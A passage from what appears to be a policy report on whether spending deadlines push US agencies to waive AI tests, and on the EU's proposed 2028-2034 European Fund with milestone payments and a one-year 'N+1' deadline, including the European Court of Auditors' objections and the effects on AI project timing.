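American records could partly show whether spending deadlines lead agencies to skip tests. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it. If officials waive tests to commit money in time, waivers should bunch in August and September, before the budget year ends. Researchers could count waivers by month and check whether the same pattern appears at agencies that can carry unspent money into the next year. The count would be reliable only if agencies reported their waivers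 properly, however, and Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security has not met even the minimal transparency standards now in force.

### The EU budget for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to use milestone payments for a much larger sum. In July 2025 it proposed a European Fund of about €865 billion, nearly 44% of the planned EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The fund would combine money for farming, poorer regions, security and much else. Each country would write one national plan, and the EU would pay most of the money as the country completed agreed steps, instead of reimbursing its bills.

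The Commission argues that its proposal would be simpler, faster and more flexible. A single plan would replace many separate programmes. Advances would be larger, and governments could claim payment for any steps they had finished. Under the recovery fund, each request had to cover a fixed set of steps, so one late project could hold up payment. Governments would also leave a quarter of the money in each plan unassigned at first, for crises and new priorities.

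The Commission would tighten the deadline too. Governments now have two or three years, depending on the fund, to spend money after the year in which the EU reserves it. Under the proposed "N+1" rule, they would have one. The European Court of Auditors agrees that this could reduce the backlog of unspent money and improve budget discipline, but warns that a shorter period favours quick projects over complex ones that might achieve more. The pressure would be worst in the early years, when large sums arrive while national offices are still learning the new system.

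The auditors also object that the final steps would be outputs, some as vague as the "number of participants" in a scheme. As in the recovery fund, payments would be based on advance estimates instead of actual costs. But the Commission would no longer have to check that a country had completed a step before paying. It would rely on governments' declarations and a yearly package of assurances, although the auditors found that some governments had declared steps complete under the recovery fund without satisfactorily meeting them. Breaking procurement rules would have no financial consequences for the government. The auditors doubt that the simplification will reach the hospitals and towns that carry out the projects.

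The European Court of Auditors' February press release, *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026), presented these points as advice to Parliament and the Council, which must agree on the law. By April the auditors had looked at the whole package and concluded that the changes would not necessarily improve spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors not convinced*.

The N+1 deadline looks hard for AI projects to meet. England's chest-scan tools needed about 21 months from planning to first results. Governments would have 24 months to claim money that the EU reserves on the first day of 2028, but little more than 12 if their plan was approved late that year. The rule for withdrawing unclaimed money would apply to a country's whole plan, though, so faster projects could make up for a slow one. A government could also claim for early steps before its AI was running, in which case what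 counts as a step matters more than the length of the deadline. Paying for a signed contract gives the government a reason to sign quickly and sort out the problems later, while paying for a completed test on local data, whatever the result, gives it a reason to start testing in the first few months.
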